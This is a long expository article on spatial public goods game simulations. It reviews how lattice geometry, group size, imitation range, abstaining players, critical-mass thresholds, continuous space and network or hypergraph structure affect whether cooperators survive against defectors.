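| Lattice | Dimensions | Neighbours | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
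| Honeycomb | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Square | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Kagome | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Triangular | 2 | 6 | 2/5 |
| Square with diagonal neighbours | 2 | 8 | 3/7 |
| Cubic | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Hypercubic | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Two-dimensional lattices with more neighbours had more cooperators at the same r/G in both versions of the game. The honeycomb lattice had the fewest cooperators and the square lattice with diagonal neighbours had the most. However, the lattices with more neighbours needed a higher r to sustain cooperation.

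In the focal version, r/G is a natural scale for comparing lattices because a cooperator with m more cooperating neighbours than a defector earns more than the defector when r/G exceeds 1/(1 + m), whatever the group size. When Flores and colleagues lowered the noise to K = 0.001, the fraction of cooperators on every lattice changed only at r/G = 1/2 and r/G = 1, the thresholds for m = 1 and m = 0. They argue that extra neighbours help cooperation by creating more arrangements in which a cooperator has more cooperating neighbours than the defector it faces.

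The outcome between these two values depended on the lattice. On the triangular lattice and the square lattice with diagonal neighbours, clusters of cooperators expanded while lines of defectors cut into them, so both strategies survived. On the honeycomb lattice, clusters could neither grow nor shrink, and the only cooperators left were in clusters formed at the start. On the ordinary square lattice, cooperators died out. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) reports the same contrast at low noise, with cooperators disappearing below r = G on the square lattice but coexisting with defectors between G/2 and G on the triangular one.

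The cubic and hypercubic lattices did not follow the two-dimensional trend in either version. Flores and colleagues conclude that adding a dimension changes more than the number of neighbours. However, these two lattices also have no triangles, while the two-dimensional lattices with six and eight neighbours have many, so the exceptions could come from the lack of triangles rather than from the extra dimensions. The two-dimensional trend also doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of clustering, because clustering mostly increases with the number of neighbours. The higher-dimensional lattices were also small, with 20 sites per side in three dimensions and 10 in four.

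### Why the square and kagome lattices change places

Groups have five members on both the square and the kagome lattice, so group size is constant when the two are compared. In the focal version, cooperation was higher on the kagome lattice, where connected players share neighbours and the cooperators inside a cluster can support those at its edge. In the overlapping version, cooperation was higher on the square lattice.

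To find out why, Flores and colleagues placed a small cluster of cooperators among defectors and ran the overlapping version 1,000 times for each cluster size, at r = 4 and K = 0.001. Each cluster had a central cooperator and up to twelve others. The researchers added these others starting with the positions that share the most groups with the central player.

| Cooperators added around the first one | Result |
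|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Cooperators always died out on both lattices |
| 3 to 5 | Cooperators survived more often on the kagome lattice |
| 6 to 12 | Cooperators survived more often on the square lattice |

On the kagome lattice, the central player shares the most groups with its four neighbours, so once cooperators fill those four positions, adding more brings little further benefit. The square lattice has eight such positions, so a cluster of cooperators has to be larger before it is secure.

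A random start with 50 per cent cooperators contains enough large clusters for cooperators to do well on the square lattice. When Flores and colleagues started with 10 per cent, cooperators died out on the square lattice but could still survive on the kagome lattice. This result confirms that cluster size determines whether cooperators get established.

Whenever cooperators survived, they settled at about 54 per cent of the population on the square lattice and 22 per cent on the kagome lattice, even if they had started from a single cluster. The level may be lower on the kagome lattice partly because a cooperator there shares three of its five groups with a neighbouring defector, compared with two on the square lattice, so more of the benefit from its contributions goes to the player it competes with. A lone defector's neighbours outearn it only if the synergy factor r is above 12.5 on the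 kagome lattice, compared with 8.33 on the square lattice.

### Groups of up to 445 players

Szolnoki and Perc kept the square lattice and increased the group size G from 5 players to 445. Each player belonged to G groups, so at the largest size its payoff came from 445 games. They scaled the noise K with group size, keeping K/G = 0.1, and used lattices of 400 to 1,600 sites per side and runs of up to ten million steps.

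They also varied the range of imitation. Players could copy one of three sets of players:

- their four nearest neighbours
- anyone in the group centred on themselves
- anyone in any of the groups they belonged to

For all three ranges, the r/G that cooperators needed to survive fell as groups grew and did not rise back towards the well-mixed value of 1. The fall was largest when players could copy only their nearest neighbours and smallest when they could copy anyone they shared a group with.

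The values of r/G that Szolnoki and Perc chose for their pictures of the lattice show how large the effect is. The pictures in which players copy within their own group use 0.74 for groups of five and 0.24 for groups of 301, values they describe as about equally far from the threshold for each group size. The threshold for groups of five is about 0.75, so the threshold for groups of 301 must be about 0.25.

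| Group size | Threshold for r/G | Threshold for r | β/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.74 | 12 |
| 301 | about 0.25 | about 75 | about 100 |

The other members of a group of 301 must therefore gain about 100 units for each unit that the contributor loses, compared with 12 in a group of five. Szolnoki and Perc write that cooperation can survive "even when the benefits of large-scale collaboration are relatively modest", but the benefits are modest only when measured per member. Their result shows that cooperators in very large groups still do better on the lattice than in random groups of the same size, but it doesn't show that cooperation needs less total benefit in large groups.

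The choice of scale also affects how the result compares with pairwise games. Szolnoki and Perc contrast their result with the traditional assumption that very large groups behave like a well-mixed population, as pairwise games usually do when players have many neighbours. As an example of this assumption, they cite *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2008), which compared 4, 8 and 24 neighbours. In a well-mixed population, no finite β/γ sustains cooperation in a donation game. An increase in the required β/γ from 12 to 100 therefore moves towards the well-mixed result, even though r/G moves away from it. Both descriptions apply to the same simulations because the linear group game is a sum of donation games.

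The fall in r/G also depends on how strongly payoffs influence imitation. In *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, Wang and Szolnoki (2023) derived thresholds for four group sizes on large square lattices where players copy members of their own group.

| Group size | Death–birth: r | Death–birth: r/G | Death–birth: β/γ | Pairwise comparison: r/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 0.71 | 10 | 1 |
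| 9 | 5.79 | 0.64 | 14 | 1 |
| 13 | 8.45 | 0.65 | 22 | 1 |
| 25 | 16.03 | 0.64 | 43 | 1 |

Under weak selection, the threshold for r/G barely changes beyond groups of nine with the death–birth rule, and it doesn't change at all with pairwise comparison. Szolnoki and Perc used pairwise comparison, so their claim that the benefit of large groups is independent of noise cannot hold when noise is very large. Wang and Su found that the threshold for r also rises with the average number of neighbours on random networks, which are irregular. On the star, another irregular network, it stays at 4 with the death–birth rule.

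### Defectors nearly vanish and then take over

Large groups also change how cooperators die out. Szolnoki and Perc started with cooperators and defectors in separate regions of a 200 by 200 lattice, with r/G just below each threshold. In groups of five, defectors advanced steadily along the borders until no cooperators remained. In groups of 301, cooperators advanced first and broke up the regions of defectors. The few remaining defectors then spread through the cooperators and had taken over the whole lattice by step 400.

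The average over 50 runs on a larger, 800 by 800 lattice showed the same difference. In groups of five at r/G = 0.7, the fraction of cooperators fell steadily to zero. In groups of 445 at r/G = 0.6, it rose considerably before falling to zero. Players in these runs could copy anyone they shared a group with. Cooperators died out at r/G = 0.6, well above the threshold of about 0.25 for groups of 301 with narrower imitation, which shows how much wide imitation harms them.

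The reversal happens because a defector's payoff depends on how many other defectors there are. A defector deep inside a region of defectors belongs to groups with few cooperators and earns little, so cooperators at the border do better. Once the region has broken up, the remaining defectors belong to groups in which almost everyone contributes. With G = 301 and r/G = 0.24, a lone defector earns 72 per game, and a cooperator whose groups contain no defectors earns 71.24. The defector outearns even the most successful cooperators on the lattice by 0.76 per game, and at K/G = 0.1 a cooperator that compares itself with the defector is almost certain to copy it.

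A lone defector has an advantage in small groups too, but large groups make it harder for cooperators to recover. A group of 301 is nearly 20 sites across, so a patch of defectors a few sites wide fills only a small part of each group and lowers the income of the defectors and nearby cooperators by almost the same amount. Cooperators at the edge of the patch can earn more than the defectors only when the patch is large enough that the cooperators' groups contain clearly fewer defectors.

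Szolnoki and Perc note that earlier work had found the opposite sequence, in which cooperators decline at first and recover after forming clusters. They consider the return of defectors the main reason large groups cannot sustain cooperation at even lower r/G. Perc and colleagues repeat this explanation in their 2013 review. Because defectors can return, a simulation that ends while they are rare would appear to show that cooperators win.

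Above the threshold, a small number of defectors can persist without taking over. Szolnoki and Perc report that the range of r in which cooperators and defectors coexist widens as groups grow. Hauert and Szabó had found the same in much smaller groups, where the range widened from 0.7 in groups of five to 1.46 in groups of nine.

### Earning from more players than one can copy

Szolnoki and Perc repeated their simulations with the focal version, in which players earn only from their own group. The two versions of the game and the three ranges of imitation give six combinations.

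| Players earn from | Copy four nearest neighbours | Copy anyone in own group | Copy anyone in any of their groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All their groups | Earn from more players than they can copy | Earn from more players than they can copy | Earn from and copy the same players |
| Own group only | Earn from more players than they can copy | Earn from and copy the same players | Can copy more players than they earn from |

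(In groups of five, a player's own group consists of its four nearest neighbours, so the first two columns differ only in larger groups.)

Large groups helped least in the bottom right combination, where the threshold in r/G was lowest at an intermediate group size and rose again in larger groups, although it stayed below the well-mixed value. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that large groups work best when players earn from people they cannot copy. This condition strengthens the effect but is not required for it, since the threshold also fell when players earned from and copied the same people.

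The effect of the imitation range appears at a fixed group size, so it doesn't depend on the yardstick. Wide imitation can harm cooperators because a rare defector outearns cooperators everywhere. Defection spreads as a compact patch if only the defector's four neighbours can copy it, but defectors appear throughout the cluster if more than a thousand players can. Wide imitation also lets defectors copy successful cooperators deep inside a cluster, so it doesn't necessarily harm cooperation on every network.

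In *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, Peña and Rochat (2012) tested the condition on other networks by letting players copy everyone in their groups instead of only their neighbours. This reduced cooperation on networks with a few highly connected hubs, as the condition predicts, because players with few connections could now copy one another, which weakened the influence of cooperating hubs. On a ring, however, the same change increased cooperation slightly but consistently.

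Inaba and Akiyama (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, varied the ranges of interaction and imitation separately on networks of 1,000 players. When players formed groups only with their direct neighbours, widening the range of imitation at first reduced cooperation, and widening it further either raised cooperation again or made no difference. When groups extended beyond direct neighbours, cooperators always died out. This seems to contradict Szolnoki and Perc, but r stayed between 2 and 6 while the groups grew, so r/G fell.

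Results for pairwise games are mixed. Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2007 that cooperation declines when there is less overlap between the players someone interacts with and those they copy. *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that cooperation breaks down if the ranges over which players interact and copy differ too much in either direction. When players interact over a wider range than they copy, too many defectors can take advantage of each cooperator. By contrast, *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) kept the interaction range fixed, varied the copying range, and found that a difference between them can increase cooperation.

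Adding partners to a pairwise game normally leaves β/γ unchanged, whereas enlarging a group at constant r/G raises β/γ almost in proportion to group size. A fair test of whether group play reverses the pairwise result would enlarge the groups while keeping β/γ constant and scaling the noise to the payoffs. Cooperators would probably do worse in larger groups under this test, because by Szolnoki and Perc's thresholds a β/γ of 12 sustains cooperation in groups of five, but groups of 301 need about 100.

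## Simulations of spatial patterns

Cooperators and defectors both earn more when more cooperators are nearby, so the shape of a patch affects whether it grows or shrinks. When r is low, scattered cooperators die out. As r rises, cooperators first survive in isolated clusters, then form a shifting mixture with defectors, then leave only isolated defectors, and finally take over the whole lattice.

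### From isolated cooperators to isolated defectors

Take a square patch of cooperators surrounded by defectors on the square lattice. The payoff formulas give the r above which every cooperator at the edge earns more than the defectors next to it:

| Patch | Focal version | Overlapping version |
|---|---|---|
| One player | never | 25/3 ≈ 8.33 |
| Two by two | 5/2 = 2.5 | 25/6 ≈ 4.17 |
| Three by three or larger | 5/2 = 2.5 | 25/8 ≈ 3.13 |

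The same values apply to a patch of defectors surrounded by cooperators. Swapping every player's strategy changes the payoffs but not the difference between a cooperator's payoff and that of the defector next to it. Above the value in the table, a patch of cooperators can therefore grow and a patch of defectors of the same shape shrinks.

In the overlapping version at K = 0.5, cooperators die out below r = 3.74. After a random start, most cooperators are alone or in small, ragged clusters and earn less than the defectors beside them. Compact blocks have an advantage on all sides once r exceeds 3.13, but random copying soon breaks up their straight edges.

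Just above the threshold, the surviving cooperators live in isolated colonies. Szabó and Hauert saw these colonies move at random over the lattice, merging and dividing. Cooperation lasts if colonies divide often enough to replace those that disappear. Directed percolation describes this kind of process. In the version they focused on, with K = 0.1 and a small cost of changing strategy, the threshold was r = 4.526. An approximation that tracks only pairs of neighbours gave 2.694, which is far too low because survival depends on the arrangement of larger clusters.

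At higher r, the colonies merge into a shifting mixture. At r = 4 in the overlapping version, a three-by-three block of cooperators has the advantage along its whole edge, but so does a two-by-two patch of defectors inside a larger block of cooperators. Above r = 4.17, these patches of defectors shrink, so defectors increasingly survive as single players or in very small clusters.

Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators earn clearly more than defectors on average wherever the two coexist. Defectors still persist because players copy only their neighbours. The highest-earning cooperators are deep inside clusters, where no defector can copy them, and many of the lowest-earning defectors have no cooperators nearby.

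### The last defector

In the focal version, a lone defector among cooperators always earns c more than its neighbours. In the overlapping version, it loses this advantage once r is high enough. On the square lattice with c = 1, all five of the defector's groups contain four cooperators, so it earns 5 × 4r/5 = 4r. A neighbouring cooperator shares two groups with the defector, and its other three groups contain only cooperators, so it earns 2 × 4r/5 + 3r − 5 = 4.6r − 5. The defector earns more when r is below 25/3.

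For a neighbour that shares w of its G groups with the defector, the general condition for the neighbour to earn more is:

r > G² / (G − w)

The more groups a defector shares with a neighbour, the more of the neighbour's contributions also benefit the defector. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) simulated a ring on which each player is linked to the two nearest players on either side. Groups have five members, as on the square lattice, but a player shares four groups with each adjacent neighbour and three with each neighbour two steps away. A lone defector earns more than any of its neighbours up to r = 12.5, and more than the adjacent ones up to r = 25.

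In simulations of the overlapping version on the square lattice at K = 0.5, defectors disappear above r = 5.49, well below 25/3. At r = 5.6, a lone defector earns 22.4 and each of its neighbours earns 20.8, so the neighbours usually copy it. But if this produces a two-by-two patch, each defector earns only 15.7 while the cooperators beside the patch earn 17.4, so the patch tends to shrink. A lone defector also copies a lower-earning neighbour in about 4 per cent of comparisons, so the last defectors disappear over time.

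### Why small clusters of cooperators die out

The payoffs also explain the single-cluster experiment by Flores and colleagues, in which small clusters survived better on the kagome lattice and larger ones on the square lattice. The experiment used the overlapping version at r = 4 with almost no noise, so the strategy that earned more at the boundary almost always spread. The table shows the least favourable comparison for a cooperator at the edge of each cluster.

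| Initial cluster | Edge cooperator earns | Defector beside it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice: three players in an L | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Square lattice: a player and its four neighbours | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Square lattice: three-by-three block | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Kagome lattice: one triangle | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Kagome lattice: a player and its four neighbours | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Clusters of up to three cooperators always died out because each cooperator earns less than every defector next to it. This is true even of a complete triangle on the kagome lattice, where the difference is only 0.2.

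On the kagome lattice, a cluster of five cooperators forms two triangles that share a corner, and it starts out secure. On the square lattice, the five form a cross. A defector between two arms benefits from both arms and the centre, and earns 4.8, while each arm earns 4.6. The cross can still survive if its arms spread outwards before defectors break them up, but it is secure only once cooperators also fill the four diagonal positions.

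A defector in one of these positions shares two groups with the centre, so it receives a large benefit from the cluster, and it stands next to cooperators who can copy it. The four positions two steps away in a straight line matter less, because cooperators in a three-by-three block already earn more than the defectors there and can replace them. Flores and colleagues describe a cluster with a cooperator in one of these four positions as the same cluster at a later time.

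Large enough clusters of cooperators are rare when few players cooperate at the start. A random start on a square lattice of 10,000 players contains about 20 complete three-by-three blocks of cooperators if half the players cooperate, but almost never contains one if only 10 per cent do. On the kagome lattice, where Flores and colleagues used 30,000 players, about a quarter of random starts with 10 per cent cooperators contain a complete cluster of five, so cooperation still has a chance.

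### Clusters that grow while defectors enter them

In the focal version on the square lattice with diagonal neighbours (G = 9), a cluster of cooperators can expand while thin lines of defectors cut into it. Flores and colleagues simulated r/G = 0.98 at K = 0.001, and the payoffs at this value of r/G explain how both can happen at once.

When a line of defectors is one site wide, the defector at its tip and the cooperator directly ahead each have seven cooperating neighbours. The defector earns 6.86 and the cooperator 6.84, so the line advances. Behind the tip, defectors also earn more than the cooperators beside them, so the line can widen. But once it is two sites wide, each defector has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.94, while the cooperators alongside earn 4.88 and push the line back, which keeps it thin. Meanwhile, the outer edges of the cluster can expand, because cooperators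 there have an advantage even at corners once r/G exceeds 1/2.

At r/G = 1.01, the cooperator ahead of the tip earns 7.08 and the defector 7.07, so the lines can no longer advance and cooperators take over. Flores and colleagues say that defectors go extinct here, but a few should remain at K = 0.001, because a lone defector would practically never copy a lower-earning neighbour. At K = 0.1, the noise in their main simulations, such mistakes happen about once in 20,000 comparisons, which is often enough to remove the last defectors during a long run.

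### Players who can abstain

Adding strategies such as punishment, reward or staying out of the game can produce new patterns. Szabó and Hauert introduced loners, who neither contribute nor take a share but receive a small fixed income, σ. The multiplied pool is divided only among the players who take part. A player who is the only participant also receives σ.

This creates a cycle like that of rock, paper and scissors. With r = 3, σ = 1 and groups of five:

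- **Defectors beat cooperators.** In a group of five cooperators, each earns 2. If one of them defects, it earns 2.4 and the others earn 1.4.
- **Loners beat defectors.** Defectors on their own earn nothing, while loners earn 1.
- **Cooperators beat loners.** Two cooperators in a group with three loners share their pool between two people and earn 2 each.

The last step works because loners reduce the number of participants. With only two participants and r = 3, each contribution returns 1.5 to the contributor, so the dilemma disappears. This effect also means that the game can't be reduced to a sum of pairwise games. A cooperator whose fellow participants all cooperate earns r − 1 whether there are one or four of them, whereas in a sum of pairwise games its payoff would change with each additional partner who cooperated instead of abstaining.

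On the lattice, the cycle produces travelling waves. Defectors advance into areas of cooperators, loners into areas of defectors, and cooperators into areas of loners. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review that discusses the two-player version, stresses that this cycle arises at the boundaries between strategies, where copying and clustering matter, rather than directly from the payoffs.

Szabó and Hauert found that with σ = 1, only loners survived below r = 2, because even a group made up entirely of cooperators earns less than loners do. All three strategies coexisted between r = 2 and r = 4.60. Above r = 4.60, loners disappeared and the game continued as if participation were compulsory. Cooperators need r = 4.526 to survive without loners, so the option to abstain lowered their threshold by more than half.

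Hauert and Szabó compared group sizes with σ = 0.8, using their own rule for scoring and copying:

| Group size | Threshold for cooperators without loners | Threshold for cooperators with loners | Loners disappear above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 1.8 | 3.15 |
| 9 | 3.265 | 2.03 | 3.7 |

The threshold falls by 0.6, 0.95 and 1.235, so abstaining helps cooperators more in larger groups. Hauert and Szabó conclude that the benefit is largest in groups of seven, but the reduction they report there, 1.35, doesn't match their thresholds. For groups of five and seven, the reduction is the largest possible at this σ, because loners always win below r = 1 + σ. In pairwise games, cooperators already survived below 1.8 without loners, so abstaining did not help them.

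Hauert and Szabó give two reasons why loners help cooperation in groups. Loners occupy sites along the edges of clusters, where defectors would otherwise be, and they reduce the number of participants. But while all three strategies coexist in group play, the average payoff stays close to the loner's payoff σ, so players would do about as well if the game didn't exist. They still do better than in a compulsory game that ends with only defectors, who earn nothing.

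Defectors are essential to the cycle, even where they are rare. Just above r = 2, Szabó and Hauert observed small islands of defectors moving through large areas of cooperators, with loners following behind. As r fell towards 2, the defectors' share shrank to zero while its fluctuations stayed the same size. On a small lattice, defectors could therefore die out by chance, after which cooperators displaced all the loners. A simulation would then show full cooperation at a value of r where all three strategies survive on a larger lattice.

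### A minimum number of contributors

In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) changed the game so that every member of a group receives r if the group has at least a minimum number of contributors, and nothing otherwise. Cooperators contribute 1 in either case. They are called active if their group reaches the minimum and inactive if it doesn't.

Three simulations started from the same random arrangement on a lattice of 400 by 400 sites. Groups had 25 members, and r/G was 0.6, so each member of a successful group received 15.

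| Minimum number of contributors | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Active cooperators stayed scattered among a majority of defectors |
| 17 | Inactive cooperators died out quickly, then areas of active cooperators spread until few defectors remained |
| 22 | Cooperators died out within about 100 steps |

When a group needs only two contributors to succeed, almost every group does, and further contributions add nothing. A defector whose 25 groups all succeed earns 25 more than a cooperator in the same position. Cooperators therefore gain little by forming clusters, and defectors replace them until contributors are so scarce that their contributions affect whether groups succeed.

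With a minimum of 17, cooperators must be close together to earn anything. In a random start with equal numbers of both strategies, about 5 per cent of groups, or more than 8,000 on this lattice, reach the minimum. Cooperation spreads from the areas these groups occupy. If enough defectors enter such an area, its groups fall below the minimum and the defectors lose their income too. In the linear game, by contrast, a defector near any cooperator receives something.

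When a group needs at least 22 cooperators to succeed, only about 12 of the 160,000 groups succeed at the start. According to Szolnoki and Perc, these few areas cannot spread because too many neighbouring defectors would have to change strategy at once, and because losing a single cooperator can make a group fail.

On square and triangular lattices at r/G = 0.6, cooperation was most common with an intermediate minimum number of cooperators per group, for all the group sizes tested. Earlier work had found that in well-mixed populations, by contrast, the share of cooperators in a stable mixture keeps rising with the minimum. The results differ because cooperation on a lattice has to spread from the few places that reach the minimum by chance.

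Szolnoki and Perc also report much more cooperation than in the linear game at the same r. But part of the increase comes from larger payoffs, because once a group reaches the minimum, everyone receives as much as if all 25 members had contributed. In a group that reaches the minimum with 17 contributors, each member gets 15, compared with 10.2 in the linear game. If two contributors are enough, each member gets 15 instead of 1.2. Comparing the games at the same total return would show how much the minimum itself helps.

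### Patterns in continuous space

*Spatial dynamics of ecological public goods* (Wakano, Nowak and Hauert, 2009) drops two assumptions of lattice models, that every site is occupied and that nobody moves. Its equations describe the densities of cooperators and defectors at each point of a continuous space. Individuals reproduce according to their payoffs, die at a constant rate and move at random. Groups have up to eight members, but fewer where the population is sparse.

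Density and cooperation then regulate each other. In crowded areas, groups are larger than r, so defectors increase and the public good declines. The population shrinks, and so do the groups. Once groups are smaller than r, contributors get back more from their own contributions than they put in, and cooperators recover. Hauert (2006), in *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, points out that this feedback cannot operate in pairwise games, because a group of two cannot become smaller and still play. This difference between group and pairwise interaction does not depend on who meets whom on a lattice.

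With the birth and death rates that Wakano and colleagues chose, a population without spatial structure dies out below r = 2.366 and can sustain both strategies just above it. In continuous space, the outcome also depends on how fast each type moves:

| r | Speed at which defectors spread, relative to cooperators | Outcome in space |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 10 times | Lasting spots and stripes, where the population would otherwise die out |
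| 2.34 | 2 times | Patterns that keep changing chaotically, where the population would otherwise die out |
| 2.40 | 10 times | Lasting spots and stripes instead of a uniform mixture |

The spots and stripes form by the mechanism that Alan Turing proposed in 1952 for patterns in living things. A local increase in cooperators raises the payoffs of both cooperators and defectors, so both multiply. The additional defectors spread quickly into the surrounding area and limit growth there, while the slower cooperators stay concentrated. At a certain distance, defectors become rare again and another peak of cooperators can form.

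Fast-moving defectors help cooperators because they don't stay in one place long enough to exploit it fully. If cooperators move faster instead, they cannot escape exploitation. According to *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, the population then either becomes uniform or dies out, as it would in a model without space.

These patterns resemble the clusters on a lattice, but cooperators on a lattice survive because they keep the same neighbours, while those in continuous space survive because the population density varies. Wakano and colleagues found that cooperation disappears from their model if the total density is held constant, because random movement keeps cooperators and defectors mixed. They also expect that even a little movement would severely hinder cooperation in the usual lattice models.

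Deliberate and random movement can have opposite effects on cooperation. *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) modelled the public good as a substance that spreads through space and that individuals consume. Patterns caused by fast-moving defectors generally raised both cooperation and the amount of the good. Patterns also formed when cooperators moved strongly towards places with more of the good, but both quantities tended to fall, so clustering alone is not evidence that a population cooperates more.

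The type of pattern can also depend on how quickly individuals learn where to move. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), simulated agents on a ring learned from experience where to move. When only cooperators learned, they gathered in dense clusters around peaks of the resource. When cooperators and defectors learned at the same rate, the clusters were weaker and did not travel together. When cooperators learned four times as fast, in every run they formed bands that moved around the ring.

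## Simulations with other ways of forming groups

On the lattices discussed so far, every player has the same number of neighbours and belongs to the same number of equally large groups. Real social networks are uneven, and few real groups consist of one person and everyone that person knows, so researchers have tried other ways of forming groups. Cooperators often still survive below r = G, but the size of the effect depends on how much each player contributes, how large the groups are and whom players copy.

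### Well-connected players and two cost rules

In 2008, Santos, Santos and Pacheco moved the overlapping game to scale-free networks, where most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. A player with k neighbours still belongs to k + 1 groups, so a hub plays far more games than other players. The researchers compared two cost rules:

- **Fixed cost per game:** a cooperator pays c in each of its groups, or (k + 1)c in total.
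- **Fixed cost per player:** a cooperator pays c in total and splits it equally, so each group receives c/(k + 1).

Perc and colleagues report that when players split a fixed cost, cooperation was viable from r/G = 0.3, where G is the average group size. This is less than half the value needed on lattices. Peña and Rochat report that with a fixed cost per game, the network helped cooperators only moderately.

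A star with a hub and nine leaves shows why splitting the cost matters. The hub belongs to ten groups and each leaf to two. With c = 1, a cooperating hub pays 10 under the fixed cost per game and 1 under the split cost. A cooperating leaf pays 2 under one rule and 1 under the other. Splitting therefore cuts the hub's costs to a tenth but only halves what it receives from each cooperating leaf. The payoff formulas give the r above which a cooperating hub earns more than a defecting leaf:

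| Cooperating leaves | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.42 |

The choice of cost rule makes no difference while the hub is the only cooperator, because splitting the cost then scales down every payoff equally. Once a few leaves have copied the hub, the hub does much better under the split cost.

Competition between hubs strengthens the effect. Each leaf that copies a cooperating hub raises that hub's payoff, while each leaf that copies a defecting hub lowers the defector's payoff. At r = 1.5 with split costs, a cooperating hub earns 3.74 when all nine of its leaves cooperate. A defecting hub earns nothing when all its leaves defect, so a neighbouring cooperative hub can easily displace it.

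Other studies reviewed by Perc and colleagues fit this explanation. Cooperation also spreads more easily if poorly connected cooperators contribute the most, or if the best-connected members of a group receive the largest shares. It spreads less easily if contributions rise with the number of neighbours, or if hubs mostly connect to other hubs.

### Groups of people who never meet

Under the usual rule, each player forms a group with all its neighbours, which puts unconnected players together. Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* that this gives those players an unrealistic influence on one another's payoffs.

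Perc and colleagues give an example of six people who work in four groups. If a network links everyone who shares a group, the usual rule turns the four groups into six, with 6, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 members. The original groups could be ABF, BCF, CDF and EF, for example. F then has five neighbours, so the usual rule puts all six people in one group, although no original group has more than three members and A never works with E.

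Researchers have replaced the usual rule with two kinds of model that represent groups explicitly. A bipartite graph has separate nodes for people and groups, and each link joins a person to a group. A hypergraph has only people as nodes and represents each group as a hyperedge, a link that can join any number of people. Peña and Rochat note that the two are mathematically equivalent. Payoffs within each group are calculated as before.

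Both models let researchers choose group sizes and the number of groups per person separately. Under the usual rule, the two are linked because a player with many neighbours is both the centre of a large group and a member of many groups. Real collaborations lack this link; for example, some scientists write far more papers than others, but the number of authors per paper varies much less.

The usual rule produces a hypergraph with as many groups as players and a large overlap between groups, so the lattice results describe one of many kinds of group structure.

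### What happened with real lists of authors

Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale*, compared two ways of forming groups in simulations based on 13,861 physicists who had written 19,465 papers. In one, each paper's authors formed a group. In the other, each scientist formed a group with all their co-authors, as under the usual rule. Players copied their co-authors in both cases.

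Cooperation started at a lower r and rose faster with the real groups. This held for both cost rules and for three ways of copying, including the Fermi rule. With a fixed cost per game, values of r between 1 and 2 were enough for cooperation in the real groups.

However, the real groups were also much smaller. Papers had 2.76 authors on average, while groups formed by the usual rule averaged 7.44 members. At r = 2, a contributor gets back 72 per cent of their own contribution in a group of the smaller average size and 27 per cent in one of the larger, so the dilemma is much milder with the real groups. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the usual rule therefore overestimates the r that cooperation needs. Their criticism of the rule is fair, but the comparison doesn't show that real groups help cooperation in any way other than by being small.

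Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph*, found an effect in the same direction in four other data sets, two of co-authors and two of people in online forums. The weak-selection thresholds they calculated for r were much higher when they replaced the groups with a network and formed new groups from it by the usual rule. This replacement also changes the size of the groups.

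*Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) explains that using real group lists also reduces the difference between the two cost rules. Someone who has written a single paper with three co-authors belongs to one real group and contributes c under either cost rule. If groups are instead formed in the usual way, from each person and their network neighbours, the same person belongs to four groups and contributes 4c if the cost is set per group, or c if it is set per person.

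### Equal groups, unequal numbers of groups

In *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011) gave all groups in a population the same size (three, four or five players) to separate the effect of hubs from that of large groups. They built populations of 5,000 players by adding one player and one group at a time. Each newcomer chose its fellow members either at random or with a preference for players who already belonged to many groups. Random choice produced modest differences in the number of groups per player, while preferential choice produced hubs. Players copied only those who earned more.

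| Cost rule | r/G at which cooperation began, random choice | r/G at which cooperation began, preferential choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per game | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Fixed cost per player | about 0.5 | about 0.2 |

Hubs lowered the threshold for cooperation only when players split their costs. Even then, in groups of four or five, the population with hubs had less cooperation at high r than the population without them. With a fixed cost per game, cooperation also rose more slowly above the threshold in the population with hubs.

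An r/G of 0.2 means that r is 0.6 in groups of three and 0.8 in groups of four. When r is below 1, a group gets back less in total than its members put in, so the population would earn more if nobody contributed. Cooperation can still spread because players copy the hub's strategy without having its position. For example, when the hub and eight leaves cooperate on the star with split costs at r = 0.9, the hub earns 1.57 and the only defecting leaf earns 0.41. If this leaf copies the hub, its payoff falls to −0.32.

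The 2010 study had already found thresholds below 1 with split costs. Its explanation is that hubs invest so little in each group that they are in practice free-riders, and others imitate them because of their high income. These results show that contributing can spread under this rule when r is below 1, but its spread then makes the population worse off.

Peña and Rochat varied the number of groups per player and the size of the groups independently, and found that unequal numbers of groups raised cooperation under both cost rules. With a fixed cost per game, the 2011 study had found that hubs had almost no effect when players chose whom to copy in proportion to payoff. The two models differed in other ways. Peña and Rochat's comparison population gave every player the same number of groups, whereas the 2011 study compared populations with hubs to ones with modest random differences. Their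 players were also more likely to copy people with whom they shared many small groups. The benefit of hubs without split costs therefore depends on the details of the model.

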